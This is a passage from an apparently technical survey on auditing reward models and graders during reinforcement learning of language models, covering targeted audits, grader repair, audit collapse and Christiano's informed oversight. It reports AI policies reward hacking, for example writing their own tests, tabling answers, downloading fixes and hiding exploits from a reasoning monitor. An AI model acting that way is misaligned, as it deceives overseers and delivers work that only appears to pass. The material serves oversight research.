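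Selection with a small $n$ also misses rare errors. In the three-output example, the blind-spot model would pick C whenever C appeared, but only 0.16% of 16-response samples include it. An overseer who looked at the winners' average quality would therefore approve the reward model, even though a policy trained on it would answer C 81% of the time. Checking winners individually is more likely to reveal the error. If every prompt had an output like C, 1,000 trusted checks on best-of-16 winners would have an 80% chance of finding at least one, compared with 10% for 1,000 random responses. The winners approximate the optimized policy that envelope sampling requires, and they take little compute to produce.

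A high win rate under the reward model's own scores is not evidence of quality. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that the highest-scoring of $n$ responses beats a fresh response with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 94% for $n = 16$, whatever the reward model rewards. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as $n$ increased, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

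### Estimates from logged rollouts

An overseer may already have trusted verdicts on rollouts from an earlier policy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses them to estimate how good a new policy would be, without generating anything. It applies the same inverse-probability weighting as an unequal random sample. Each logged output counts in proportion to how much more likely the new policy is to write it:

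$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The weighted average is correct on average if the old policy could have produced everything the new one does. But each weight is a product of $T$ factors, one per token, and *VESPO* (2026) notes that its variance grows exponentially with length. If the factors are independent and each has a variance of 0.01, the average squared weight after 1,000 tokens is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. The 128,000 rollouts of the invented coding pipeline would then give an estimate about as precise as six rollouts from the new policy, even if the overseer had trusted verdicts on all of them.

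*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) simulated this for sequences of 25 to 400 tokens. For medium and large changes in the policy, the typical error grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, even though the simulation used exact probabilities. Generating new outputs and judging them directly gave an error of about 0.01 at every length. Logged rollouts were still usable when the policy had changed only slightly.

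Weighting can also forecast a new policy's true reward before the policy exists. Since ideal training multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r(y)}$, the overseer can weight logged outputs by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and take the weighted average of their trusted verdicts. This avoids the product over tokens, but it can't account for outputs missing from the log. In the three-output example, a log of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of not including C. If C is missing, the overseer would forecast a true reward of 0.99, but training on the blind-spot model would produce −0.63.

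## Auditing rewards while a policy is learning from them

An overseer can't tell from a log of old outputs, or from any check made before training, what a policy will produce once training has changed it. Reinforcement learning makes accepted outputs more common, including the wrong ones. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong can therefore rise long after the overseer has measured it, and new kinds of wrongly accepted output can appear once the policy can produce them.

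In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 software repositories with known loopholes. Its fine-tuning data had included 3,000 examples of cheating, yet before reinforcement learning the model produced no wrong passes in 960 attempts at separate test tasks. An overseer using the rule of three would have put the rate below about 0.3%. During reinforcement learning, wrong passes stayed rare for about 50 steps, then spread quickly. They made up 66% of rollouts in the last ten of 160 steps and reached 83% on the test tasks.

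The time a policy takes to find a fault varies a lot. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment with eight biases planted in AI judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, the policy could overwrite its grader. Its early attempts failed and then stopped for a while, but later attempts succeeded. A falling rate of wrong passes therefore doesn't mean the danger is over.

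A grader can also become less accurate without changing, because its accuracy depends on what it scores. One judge that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a strong one.

An overseer who wants to know what the policy is learning should sample from the rewarded rollouts. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run in which 12% of all attempts in one coding environment recovered the reference code from places such as leftover build files. Among attempts that earned a reward, the share was 43%.

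### When wrong passes gain on correct ones

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the share of wrong passes grows. The simplest policy, in which every output has its own adjustable number, shows the idea. Suppose the policy can produce a correct pass $G$, a wrong pass $H$ and a rejected output $N$. Both passes earn a reward of 1, and the policy's average reward is $p$. Under plain policy-gradient training, the gap between the numbers for $H$ and $G$ changes at the rate

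$$(1-p)\,\bigl(\pi(H)-\pi(G)\bigr)$$

The wrong pass gains on the correct one only if it is already more common. In a language model, however, all outputs share the same weights, so learning one kind of output can make another more likely. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the weights must move to make correct passes, wrong passes and rejected outputs more likely, and let $w$ be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Moya and colleagues proved that $w$ grows exactly when

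$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + w\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if moving the policy from rejected outputs towards correct ones also moves it from correct outputs towards wrong passes. A small initial share of wrong passes can then grow. The second term increases with $w$, so growth can lead to further growth. For the simplest policy, the whole expression is $2w-1$, which gives the threshold of one half.

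In a small simulated problem, correctness fell throughout training when half of the outputs the grader accepted at the start were wrong. When 30% were wrong at the start, correctness rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it kept rising. The reward rose in all three cases. The analysis assumes that the grader is fixed and never rejects correct work.

### What training records cannot reveal

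Moya and colleagues proved that training records alone can't be used to establish whether wrong passes exist, even if they include every prompt, output and verdict, as well as the weights and gradients. An overseer may therefore not be able to notice the change from these records.

The argument compares a case in which every output the grader accepted is correct with one in which some accepted outputs are wrong. The grader gives the same verdicts in both cases, so training proceeds identically and produces the same records. Any alarm computed from these records must therefore go off equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

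An overseer who knows that some accepted outputs are wrong still can't tell from the records which ones they are. So no automatic correction that uses only the records can guarantee fewer wrong passes without also making correct outputs less likely. If the correct and wrong passes were swapped, the correction would be the same, but it would reduce correct passes instead of wrong ones.

The theorem assumes that nobody uses knowledge of the task. A programmer who reads a patch and sees a prepared table of answers knows that the patch is wrong, and the grader's verdicts don't contain this knowledge. So logging more rewards and gradients can't replace trusted checks, but even a few trusted checks can help a lot.

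Moya and colleagues tested auditing during training on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. Ordinary training produced a policy that passed on 99.4% of test prompts but was correct on only 2.2%. They then audited a random quarter of the accepted outputs during training and used the results to push the policy away from wrong outputs that the grader accepted, in a direction chosen not to change how fast the acceptance rate grew. This policy was correct on 95.2% of test prompts, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted output.

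*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) describes a method that needed even fewer checks. When a policy trained on arithmetic learned only from an exploitable reward model, its accuracy fell from 82% to 32%. Checking 5% of the answers and using the results to correct the estimated outcomes of the rest raised accuracy to 98%, the same as checking every answer.

### How much one pass teaches

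Because GRPO compares each attempt with its siblings, the effect of a wrong pass depends on how many other attempts at the same prompt also pass. If $k$ of $K$ attempts pass and all the failures earn the same reward, the advantage of each pass is

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

The two reward values cancel out, so only the number of passes matters. In a group of 16 attempts, a passing attempt has an advantage of 2.56 when two pass and 0.56 when twelve do. When all 16 pass, the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

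A wrong pass is therefore most harmful on a hard prompt, where few attempts pass and a larger share of those passes is wrong, as calculated earlier.

### Choosing what to check and how to penalize it

Li and colleagues used this to decide how to allocate a limited number of trusted checks during training. Their method, published in October 2026, repeats four steps for each batch.

1. Sort the groups by number of passes, starting with the fewest and leaving out groups with none.
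2. Run the trusted check on every pass in a group before moving to the next, until the checks reach a fixed share of all passes in the batch. If the next group is too big for the remaining budget, check it with a probability that keeps the expected cost on target.
3. Replace the reward of each wrong pass that the check catches.
4. Calculate the advantages from the new rewards and update the policy.

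Li and colleagues give a caught wrong pass the *reflected penalty*, $2b-a$, where $a$ is the normal reward for a pass and $b$ is the reward for a failure. This is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it, whereas the obvious choice would be $b$ itself. In their LeetCode environment $a$ is 3.5 and $b$ is 0.5, so the reflected penalty is −2.5. The table shows its effect on a group with four wrong passes and twelve failures.

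| Reward for the four wrong passes | Advantage of each wrong pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not checked) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Treating the wrong passes as failures makes all 16 rewards equal, so the policy learns nothing from the group. The reflected penalty turns the push towards wrong passes into an equal push away from them.

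The order of the groups matters because a trusted check takes the same effort in every group but does more good in some than in others. With twelve checks, an overseer could cover six groups with two passes each or one group with twelve. If all of these passes are wrong, checking the six groups could reverse about 4.6 times as much total advantage as checking the one.

Li and colleagues proved that checking the groups with the fewest passes first leaves the least total advantage on wrong passes, as long as a check is worth no more in groups with many passes than in groups with few. The proof compares only methods that choose whole groups by their pass counts and use one fixed penalty. On snapshots from real training runs, this rule was the best such method in 123 of 144 cases and almost the best in the others.

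### Results on LeetCode and Countdown-Code

The LeetCode runs started from a policy that had learned to write its own test function for the grader to run, so 24% of its rollouts were already wrong passes. The runs lasted 40 steps, with a budget of 33% of the passes. Every audit below used the reflected penalty and was run with three random seeds.

| Passes that received a trusted check | Wrong passes in the last ten steps | Trusted checks used |
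|---|---|---|
| None (one seed) | 53% | 0 |
| Random individual passes | 46–56% | About 2,650 on average |
| All passes in random groups | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| All passes in the groups with the fewest | Under 0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

In the first five steps, checks on the groups with the fewest passes found a wrong pass 55% to 63% of the time, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. Wrong passes then nearly disappeared. Because the budget was a share of all passes, the number of checks fell too, so the best method also used the fewest checks.

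The difference carried over to new problems. Wrong passes made up 49% to 62% of answers after audits of randomly chosen groups, but at most 0.3% after audits of the groups with the fewest passes. The latter audits nearly eliminated the cheating but did not detectably change the share of programming problems the policy solved correctly.

A policy can also keep using the trick of writing its own test function when its answers are correct. When groups were audited at random, 84% to 95% of responses late in training did this, including nearly all of the correct ones. Those correct responses earned full reward, which reinforced the behavior. When the audits targeted the groups with the fewest passes, under 0.4% of responses did this.

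Choosing the right groups to audit isn't enough without the reflected penalty. Auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left 46% wrong passes when caught wrong passes earned the same reward as failures, compared with 0.04% under the reflected penalty. Even checking every pass left between 1% and 21% without the penalty.

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in Countdown-Code, an environment where the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy writes both a solution file and a test, and the most common way to cheat is to change the target in the solution file. In one run, training with random group audits ended with 50% wrong passes, while training with targeted audits ended with 0.08% and produced a policy that solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems. Over 40 steps, the targeted audits used 1,403 trusted checks, 28% of the 5,089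 that a full audit needed. With each of three seeds, accuracy on new problems stayed within about two percentage points of the accuracy under a full audit.

The same experiments show that a good method for measuring a fault rate may be a poor one for training. Li and colleagues checked individual passes at random and scaled up each correction with Horvitz–Thompson weighting, which gives the same average correction as a full audit. With a 28% chance of being checked, a caught wrong pass received a reward of −5.94 instead of −0.8. This suppressed wrong passes, but final accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with the targeted audits. A full audit did not cause this loss of accuracy, so the likely cause is the large random variation in the corrections.

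Those runs left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because the method works badly with it. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has four wrong passes and four failures. If the check catches one wrong pass, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.42, but the other three wrong passes still get +0.59 each, more than the +0.17 each failure gets. In a run that kept the division, 19% of late rollouts were wrong passes.

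Li and colleagues also tried Moya and colleagues' correction, which they had to adapt to a different optimizer, and wrong passes rose to 65%. The original guarantees do not hold for that optimizer, so this result doesn't refute the theory, but it does suggest that the correction's success on digit sequences may not carry over easily to other tasks.

### When the audits fail

Before a run, Li and colleagues could estimate whether an audit method would work by adding up the advantages that wrong passes would still receive on about 1,000 prompts. If the total was negative, they predicted that wrong passes would fall below 2% of rollouts. If it was positive, they predicted that wrong passes would stay at 10% or more. The predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had been registered in advance.

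The three registered failures were near misses that ended between the two thresholds, at 2.19%, 3.44% and 7.9%. Four of the six failures overall involved a much heavier penalty of −11.5. In one of these runs, wrong passes fell to about 2%, rose to 10% by the end of the 40 steps, and reached 45% within ten steps of a continuation. The size of the total also poorly predicted which method would work best. A more complicated audit rule produced a more negative total than the simple rule, but from the same starting point it ended with 48% wrong passes, compared with 31% for the simple rule.

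An audit budget can also be too small. When Li and colleagues checked 10% of passes on LeetCode, the targeted audits left wrong-pass rates of 40% and 45% in two runs. When they checked 20%, the rate was below 0.3%.

In the LeetCode runs, the successful audits used about 34 trusted checks per step. At that rate, the 500 steps of the invented coding pipeline would need about 17,000 checks, costing $34,000. Checking every rollout would cost far more, at $256,000, but $34,000 is still 17 times the overseer's $2,000 budget, which pays for two checks per step. Two checks per step are too few to guide the training, but they can reveal a problem. If a fifth of the passes were wrong, ten random checks over five steps would have an 89% chance of finding at least one wrong pass, and the developer could then stop the run and look for the loophole.

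The approach assumes that the trusted check is reliable and that its errors do not depend on the policy. In both environments, the check was a program that took few resources to run. A check with blind spots would push the policy towards whatever the check misses, as an ordinary grader does. Lu and colleagues add that real software repositories usually come only with their own tests, so an overseer may have no stronger check to use. Li and colleagues also used small models and short runs that began after wrong passes had become common. They haven't tested whether the method prevents the problem from starting, or how long the improvement lasts.

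### Repairing the grader during training

An overseer who finds a loophole can also close it while training continues. Lu and colleagues built a system that does this. Software examines what the submitted code did, such as editing protected tests or reading hidden files, and an AI model then proposes a repair to the environment. The system accepts the repair only if the task and its tests remain intact, the exploit fails, and the reference solution and earlier honest solutions still pass. The rollout that exposed the loophole keeps its original reward, but later steps use the repaired environment. The system also applies the same fix to similar repositories.

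Leaving the reward unchanged during an audit avoids teaching the policy to hide what it is doing. Lu and colleagues had an AI monitor read the policy's reasoning, and they penalized the rollouts it flagged. The policy learned to disguise its exploits, and after step 67 the monitor caught fewer than 1% of them.

| Response to a suspicious rollout | Wrong passes, average over training | New tasks solved within eight attempts |
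|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a monitor that reads the reasoning | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Remove the task from training | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Penalty based on what the code did | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Learn nothing from that rollout | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Removing suspicious tasks eliminated 251 of the 256 by step 55, leaving the policy to train on the remaining five. The repair system also did better than repairs made only before training. But the researchers chose the kinds of loophole in the training tasks and designed the detectors for them, which real overseers can't do in advance. They also spread 20 training runs over nearly as many conditions, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

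### When a better policy makes a component look worse

Since old measurements go out of date, an overseer may keep testing the reward component on the policy's newest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that this can make a good component look bad, a problem they call *audit collapse*.

Suppose an output succeeds only if it meets two conditions, $F$ and $M$. For a mathematics problem, $F$ could be that the answer is in the required format and $M$ that it is correct. One component of the reward scores only $F$. The overseer tests this component by measuring how often it scores a successful output above a failed one, counting ties as half. This is the *AUC*, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

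Some of the failed outputs break $F$, while others meet $F$ but break $M$. The AUC is the average over these two kinds of failure:

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $q$ is the share of failed outputs that meet $F$. $A_{\text{own}}$ is how often the component scores a success above an output that breaks $F$, which is what the developer built it to do. $A_{\text{cross}}$ is how often it scores a success above an output that meets $F$ but breaks $M$.

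A perfect component for $F$ has an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 1. Its $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.5, because it gives all outputs that meet $F$ the same score, whether or not they meet $M$. Its AUC is therefore $1-q/2$. As the policy learns to meet $F$, the remaining failures are mostly failures to meet $M$, so $q$ rises and the AUC falls. Cieślak and Łubiński observed this when they trained a model on school mathematics problems.

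| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in the required format | 42% | 98% |
| Successful outputs | 30% | 65% |
| $q$, share of failures in the required format | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUC of a perfect format component | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| AUC of the actual format component | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| $A_{\text{own}}$ of the actual format component | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The actual component worked almost perfectly throughout, yet its AUC fell to about the level of guessing. The low AUC doesn't show whether the component works, because any value of $A_{\text{own}}$ from 0 to 1 is possible when $q$ is at least as large as both the AUC and one minus the AUC. Before training, an AUC of 0.92 with $q$ at 0.16 meant that $A_{\text{own}}$ was at least 0.90, but after training the AUC gave no information about $A_{\text{own}}$.

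The test can even prefer a worse component. Suppose one component is better at its own job by $\Delta_{\text{own}}$, while another has a higher $A_{\text{cross}}$ by $\Delta_{\text{cross}}$ because it also picks up some information about $M$. The overall AUC favors the second component when

$$q > \frac{\Delta_{\text{own}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}}+\Delta_{\text{cross}}}$$

In an engine-design task, a learned component that scored whether a design was feasible had an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 0.966 and an $A_{\text{cross}}$ of 0.519. A perfect component has 1 and 0.5, so the learned component has the higher AUC when $q$ is above 0.64. The actual $q$ was 0.97, which gave the learned component an AUC of 0.532, compared with 0.515 for the perfect one. In the mathematics task, the perfect component still had the higher AUC because the learned component's $A_{\text{cross}}$ was below 0.5 after training.

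### Retraining a component on the wrong failures

An overseer who sees the AUC fall may retrain the component on the policy's latest outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested the consequences on programs that must process heart recordings within limits on time and memory. The component had to recognize programs that met these limits. After the policy's training, few or none of its outputs broke the limits. The researchers retrained two types of component for each of two policies, then tested the retrained components on outputs from before the policy's training.

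| Component | AUC for recognizing programs that meet the limits |
|---|---|
| Not retrained | 1.00 |
| Retrained on new outputs, labeled by overall success | 0.52–0.91 |
| Retrained on new outputs, labeled by whether they meet the limits | 0.77–1.00 |
| Retrained with the same labels, plus an equal number of old outputs | 1.00 |

Training on labels for overall success taught the component to predict something other than whether programs broke the limits. Even with correct labels, one component got much worse because the new data contained too few programs that broke the limits. Selecting programs with the components retrained on overall success raised the share of selected programs that broke the limits by 1 to 6 percentage points. Adding the old outputs to the new data, including failures that the policy no longer produced, prevented the damage.

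The problem arises when the component is meant to judge only one part of success, the overseer tests it on the current policy's outputs against overall success, and the overseer uses the result to decide which component to keep or when to retrain it. The overseer can avoid the problem by labeling each failure with its cause and measuring $A_{\text{own}}$ directly, but this gets expensive as the policy improves. When $q$ is 0.96, finding 50 failures of the kind the component is meant to judge requires labeling about 1,250 failures, which costs about $2,500 at $2 each.

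A solution that needs fewer resources is to keep failures from early in training and test the component on them again. The overseer can mix stored failures of both kinds at two different known values of $q$, then calculate both parts of the AUC from the results. For instance, AUCs of 0.89 at $q = 0.2$ and 0.59 at $q = 0.8$ give $A_{\text{own}} = 0.99$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.49$. But old failures may differ from the ones a later policy would produce. In one case, $A_{\text{own}}$ fell from 0.965 to 0.821 on outputs of a different kind.

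The formula is exact, but the evidence of harm from retraining comes from small classifiers. Cieślak and Łubiński didn't retrain a large language model or continue reinforcement learning with a retrained component. They claim that the loop's parts are in common use, but not that any developer runs this exact loop.

### Log audits across 147 environments

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning audited rewards throughout a training run. The company used 147 environments to train a model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams of up to nine agents. Every one to three days, researchers ran four kinds of checks on the logs of between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions.

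1. They looked for sessions that broke basic rules, such as having more than one final result.
2. They measured how many sessions ended because of software errors.
3. They searched for suspicious commands and text, such as reads of the grader's files, downloads from code-hosting sites, and reference answers in feedback.
4. They looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and reconstructed the submitted work from the three best sessions in each environment to see what it did.

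They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the whole run they made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The most common fault that the policy could exploit was leakage of the reference answer, hidden test names or scoring criteria, which affected 60 environments. In 16 environments, a constant or trivial answer could earn much of the score.

The search for repeated scores exposed one of these in an environment where agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in browsers. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result. In another environment, the highest-scoring session built a table of expected outputs instead of a working compiler. It scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289.

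These checks don't contradict Moya and colleagues' theorem, because the researchers used their own knowledge of what honest work looks like. A repeated score only flags a submission, and someone still has to read it to find out whether it deserved its reward. An exploit that leaves no unusual commands or scores could go unnoticed. To estimate the overall rate of wrong passes, an overseer would have to add a small random sample of rewarded sessions to each round.

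When the researchers closed one loophole, agents often found another way to cheat. After the researchers removed the solutions from the version history of one set of coding tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Blocking all network access would have prevented honest work in some environments, so the researchers allowed only certain downloads.

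The audits also found rewards that were too low. When the environment reports a server failure as a score of zero, the policy learns to avoid whatever it was doing at the time. Some of the new protections caused similar errors by blocking legitimate programs. Zarov and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the effect of each protection on real rollouts and making every block reversible.

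## When the overseer knows less than the component it checks

All the methods so far need a trusted check. A check that detects only a share $s$ of the faults is still useful, because $n$ clean results limit the fault rate to about $3/(ns)$. But to estimate $s$, someone more expert has to re-examine a few items, and nobody can do this when no available checker is as expert as the component. If no available check detects a certain kind of fault, $s$ is zero for that kind, and no number of clean results limits how common it is.

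One AI judge described earlier rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If this judge checked 400 answers and rejected none, the upper bound on the share of wrong answers would be 1.1% for the weak model and 4.4% for the strong one. The researchers could measure this difference in rejection rates because they had the right answers, which an overseer lacks when its model outperforms every available expert.

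### Christiano's argument for informed oversight

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls this the problem of *informed oversight*. He argues that it isn't enough for the overseer to be smarter than the policy.

1. The overseer rates the policy's actions, and training makes highly rated actions more likely. The policy therefore learns to do whatever the overseer will rate highly.
2. Suppose the overseer is better informed than the policy about whether an action is good. The policy then has no information that separates a good action from a highly rated one, so aiming for high ratings amounts to aiming for good actions.
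3. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that the overseer is better informed. The computation that produced an action is itself evidence about the action, and the overseer may not have access to it.
4. The policy can therefore find actions that it has the information to recognize as bad but that the overseer rates highly, and training reinforces them.
5. To prevent this, the overseer must know everything the policy knows about the action.

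A policy "knows" something, in this sense, if its computation uses the information. It doesn't need to have any intention to deceive.

Christiano's first example is plagiarism. Someone asks an AI system for an original picture, and the system copies an existing one with a few changes. The system needs to look at only one picture to do this, but an overseer has to consider every picture the system could have used to rule out copying. Even a much smarter overseer may lack the time for that search. A log would record the lookup if the system found the original while drawing, but if it memorized the picture during training, the only trace is in its weights.

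The other example is computer security. An overseer wants an AI system to prevent attacks, and rewards it when no attack appears to have happened. The system searches for actions that make the overseer believe there was no attack, and disabling the alarms is one of them. Recording every bit that crosses the network doesn't solve the problem, because a harmless-looking sequence of bits can do great damage, and the overseer has to understand what the bits do to recognize it.

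In the invented coding pipeline, the policy might have learned from its training data that a certain library mishandles long passwords. It could then write a login patch that passes every test but lets attackers in. A trusted checker who doesn't know about the fault would approve the patch.

The overseer could ask the policy to explain its actions, for instance by listing the existing pictures most similar to the one it made. But pointing out a similarity can lower the rating, so training can reward the policy for leaving it out. Christiano considers training a model both to act well and to reveal what counts against its actions an unsolved problem.

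### Judging short steps, and judging them rarely

Some work has consequences too distant for any overseer to judge. For such work, Christiano proposes judging the reasoning instead, which can be done in the short term. People judge single steps, training produces a model that takes good steps, and the model then reasons for much longer than anyone could follow. This helps only if judging one step takes much less effort than running the whole computation. It also assumes that good steps add up to a good result, but a series of sensible edits can still leave a program insecure.

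An overseer who knows everything the policy knows will probably cost more to run than the policy. If the overseer costs $c$ times as much per output and judges a share $f$ of the outputs, oversight adds $cf$ times the policy's cost. An overseer ten times as expensive can therefore judge at most one output in ten before oversight costs more than the policy. Li and colleagues' successful audits on LeetCode checked about 34 of 256 rollouts per step, or 13%. With an overseer ten times as expensive, those checks would have cost about 1.3 times as much as generating the rollouts.

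Christiano hopes that training methods can learn from such infrequent ratings. One reader doubted that a few ratings contain enough information to determine what the overseer wants. The audits during training described earlier give some reason for optimism, since checking 5% of the answers was enough in one arithmetic task. But the checks in that task were reliable, and an informed overseer is meant for cases where reliable checks don't yet exist.

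### Why not reject whatever the overseer cannot understand?

In a published discussion of the argument, a commenter asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action it didn't understand. The policy would then be no better than the overseer, but developers could build a stronger overseer later and repeat the process.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who rejects them gives up much of what makes a capable model useful. A stronger overseer may eventually understand those actions, but by then a stronger policy will have found others that are even harder to understand. Developers who accept this loss of usefulness would fall behind those who don't.

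The commenter then suggested that the overseer could approve such an action after seeing that it works. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, because the policy may know why an action that appeared to work was actually bad. How serious this is depends on whether the result can be checked. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that no human player can tell the Go program AlphaZero which move to make next, but anyone can determine who won the game. Approving AlphaZero's unexplained moves because they win is therefore safe. In computer security, however, an undetected attack looks the same as no attack, so an overseer can't safely approve an unexplained action just because it appears to work.

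Christiano also doubts that "actions we understand" is a usable category, because every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't. Giving the overseer the policy's training data might help, but training extracts complicated regularities that the overseer may not find by reading the data.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* accepts that the overseer will miss most forbidden actions and makes the penalty for the rest very large. Suppose a forbidden action earns a reward of 1 if it escapes notice, and the overseer detects it with probability $p$. The action loses reward on average if the penalty $P$ satisfies

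$$P > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a detection rate of 1%, the penalty must exceed 99. A large enough penalty exists for any rate above zero, but large penalties make the overseer's errors very harmful. If it wrongly accuses 1% of honest actions, a penalty of 99 reduces their average reward from 1 to 0. Large, rare penalties also make training erratic, which probably explains why accuracy fell when Li and colleagues scaled up theirs. No penalty is large enough to deter a fault the overseer can never detect.

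### Searching a model's history for the last one that oversight can handle

A participant in the same discussion proposed inspecting the whole series of models produced during training, not just the last one. A stronger overseer, built from an earlier model, looks for signs that the models are developing a way to fool it. If it finds one, the developer returns to the last model before the sign appeared and retrains from there with a correction.

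Inspecting every model would take a lot of work, so the proposal uses binary search. The overseer first inspects the middle model. If oversight works there, the overseer moves to the middle of the later half, and otherwise to the middle of the earlier half, and so on. For a run with 500 checkpoints, the overseer needs nine inspections to find the last model on which oversight works.

The search requires that once oversight has failed for one model, it also fails for all later ones. Otherwise, the search may stop in the wrong place. The overseer must also be able to tell whether oversight worked. Refereed delegation uses a similar search, but there the two providers' records visibly differ at the first error, whereas a model that fools its overseer produces no such difference. The proposer answered that the overseer doesn't have to be certain, because the developer can retrain any model the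 overseer is unsure about to be easier to understand.

The other participant in the discussion objected that nobody had explained what "looking for attacks" would consist of, and the proposer agreed that this was the hard part and still an open question. The other participant also doubted that ruling out some kinds of attack would be enough, since a guarantee would have to cover all of them.

Another doubt was that the attack may come from the training process rather than the model. A policy working on something unrelated could happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training would then reinforce whatever reasoning led to the high rating, and an overseer searching the policy's reasoning for a plan to deceive would find none. The wrong passes described in earlier sections fit this pattern, since a policy can learn to exploit a loose test without planning to deceive.

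The proposer expected training to change models gradually, so there would always be a recent model the overseer could handle. The critic replied that future training methods might make sudden jumps. Even current methods can change a policy's behavior quickly. In Lu and colleagues' coding experiment, wrong passes spread so suddenly that an overseer with only a few widely spaced checkpoints could easily have missed the start.

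The training history can contain information that the final model lacks. For example, training might search for a way to mislead the overseer and leave only the result in the weights, like an entry in a lookup table. Someone inspecting the final model would find the entry but not the search that produced it.

### Ascription universality

Informed oversight requires an overseer who knows what the policy knows. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to make this requirement precise by defining *ascription universality*, the property an overseer has when it is at least as well informed as any computation it has to judge.

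Applying the definition first requires establishing what the overseer and the policy each believe. The overseer answers questions, so one can ask it. A policy may not answer truthfully, or at all, so its beliefs have to be inferred from its behavior or internal workings. For example, if a program outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, it is reasonable to say that the program knows the number is prime. Similarly, a chess program's moves reveal which positions it treats as winning. The overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method of this kind would find in the policy.

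The definition then compares the two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of an observer, such as the developer's engineers. Let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the observer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}_1$ for the overseer's and $\mathbb{E}_2$ for the policy's. The overseer *dominates* the policy if, for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1,\mathbb{E}_2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1,\mathbb{E}_2)\big]$$

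An overseer dominates a policy if an observer who learns both of their estimates always adopts the overseer's. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a patch is secure at 90%, while the policy's internal workings imply 20%. If the overseer dominates the policy, the observer should still say 90%. If the observer would move towards 20%, the policy has information that the overseer missed.

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, so the definition uses a family of overseers, with an overseer $A[C]$ for each computation $C$. Ideally, $A[C]$ is only slightly more powerful than $C$. The family is ascription universal if $A[C]$ dominates $C$ for every $C$.

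Such an overseer would solve the problem of informed oversight. Suppose it rewards each action $a$ with its estimate of the action's true value, $\mathbb{E}_1[U(a)]$. If the policy chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$ because the reward is higher, the overseer expects $a_1$ to be more valuable. By dominance, the observer expects this too, whatever the policy knows. In the plagiarism example, if the policy knows which picture it copied, the overseer would also know and would reduce the reward.

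Christiano uses an example to show why this is demanding but perhaps not hopeless. A program searches for simple rules that predict a set of past answers, then applies the best ones to new questions. People would have good reason to trust its predictions, so the overseer can't ignore them. But an overseer with access to the same past answers could check how well the rules explain them, conclude that the rules are probably true, and reason from them. This gets harder when the program's knowledge takes an unfamiliar form. If the program simulates every atom in a room, the overseer has to work out from the atoms what the people there are doing.

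Christiano calls this definition preliminary, and it doesn't specify which methods of inferring beliefs are reasonable. It also depends on the observer, so engineers at one company might trust an overseer that an outside auditor would not, if the auditor knows something the overseer doesn't. An overseer that was persuasive for bad reasons could also satisfy the definition, which covers only what the observer would believe.

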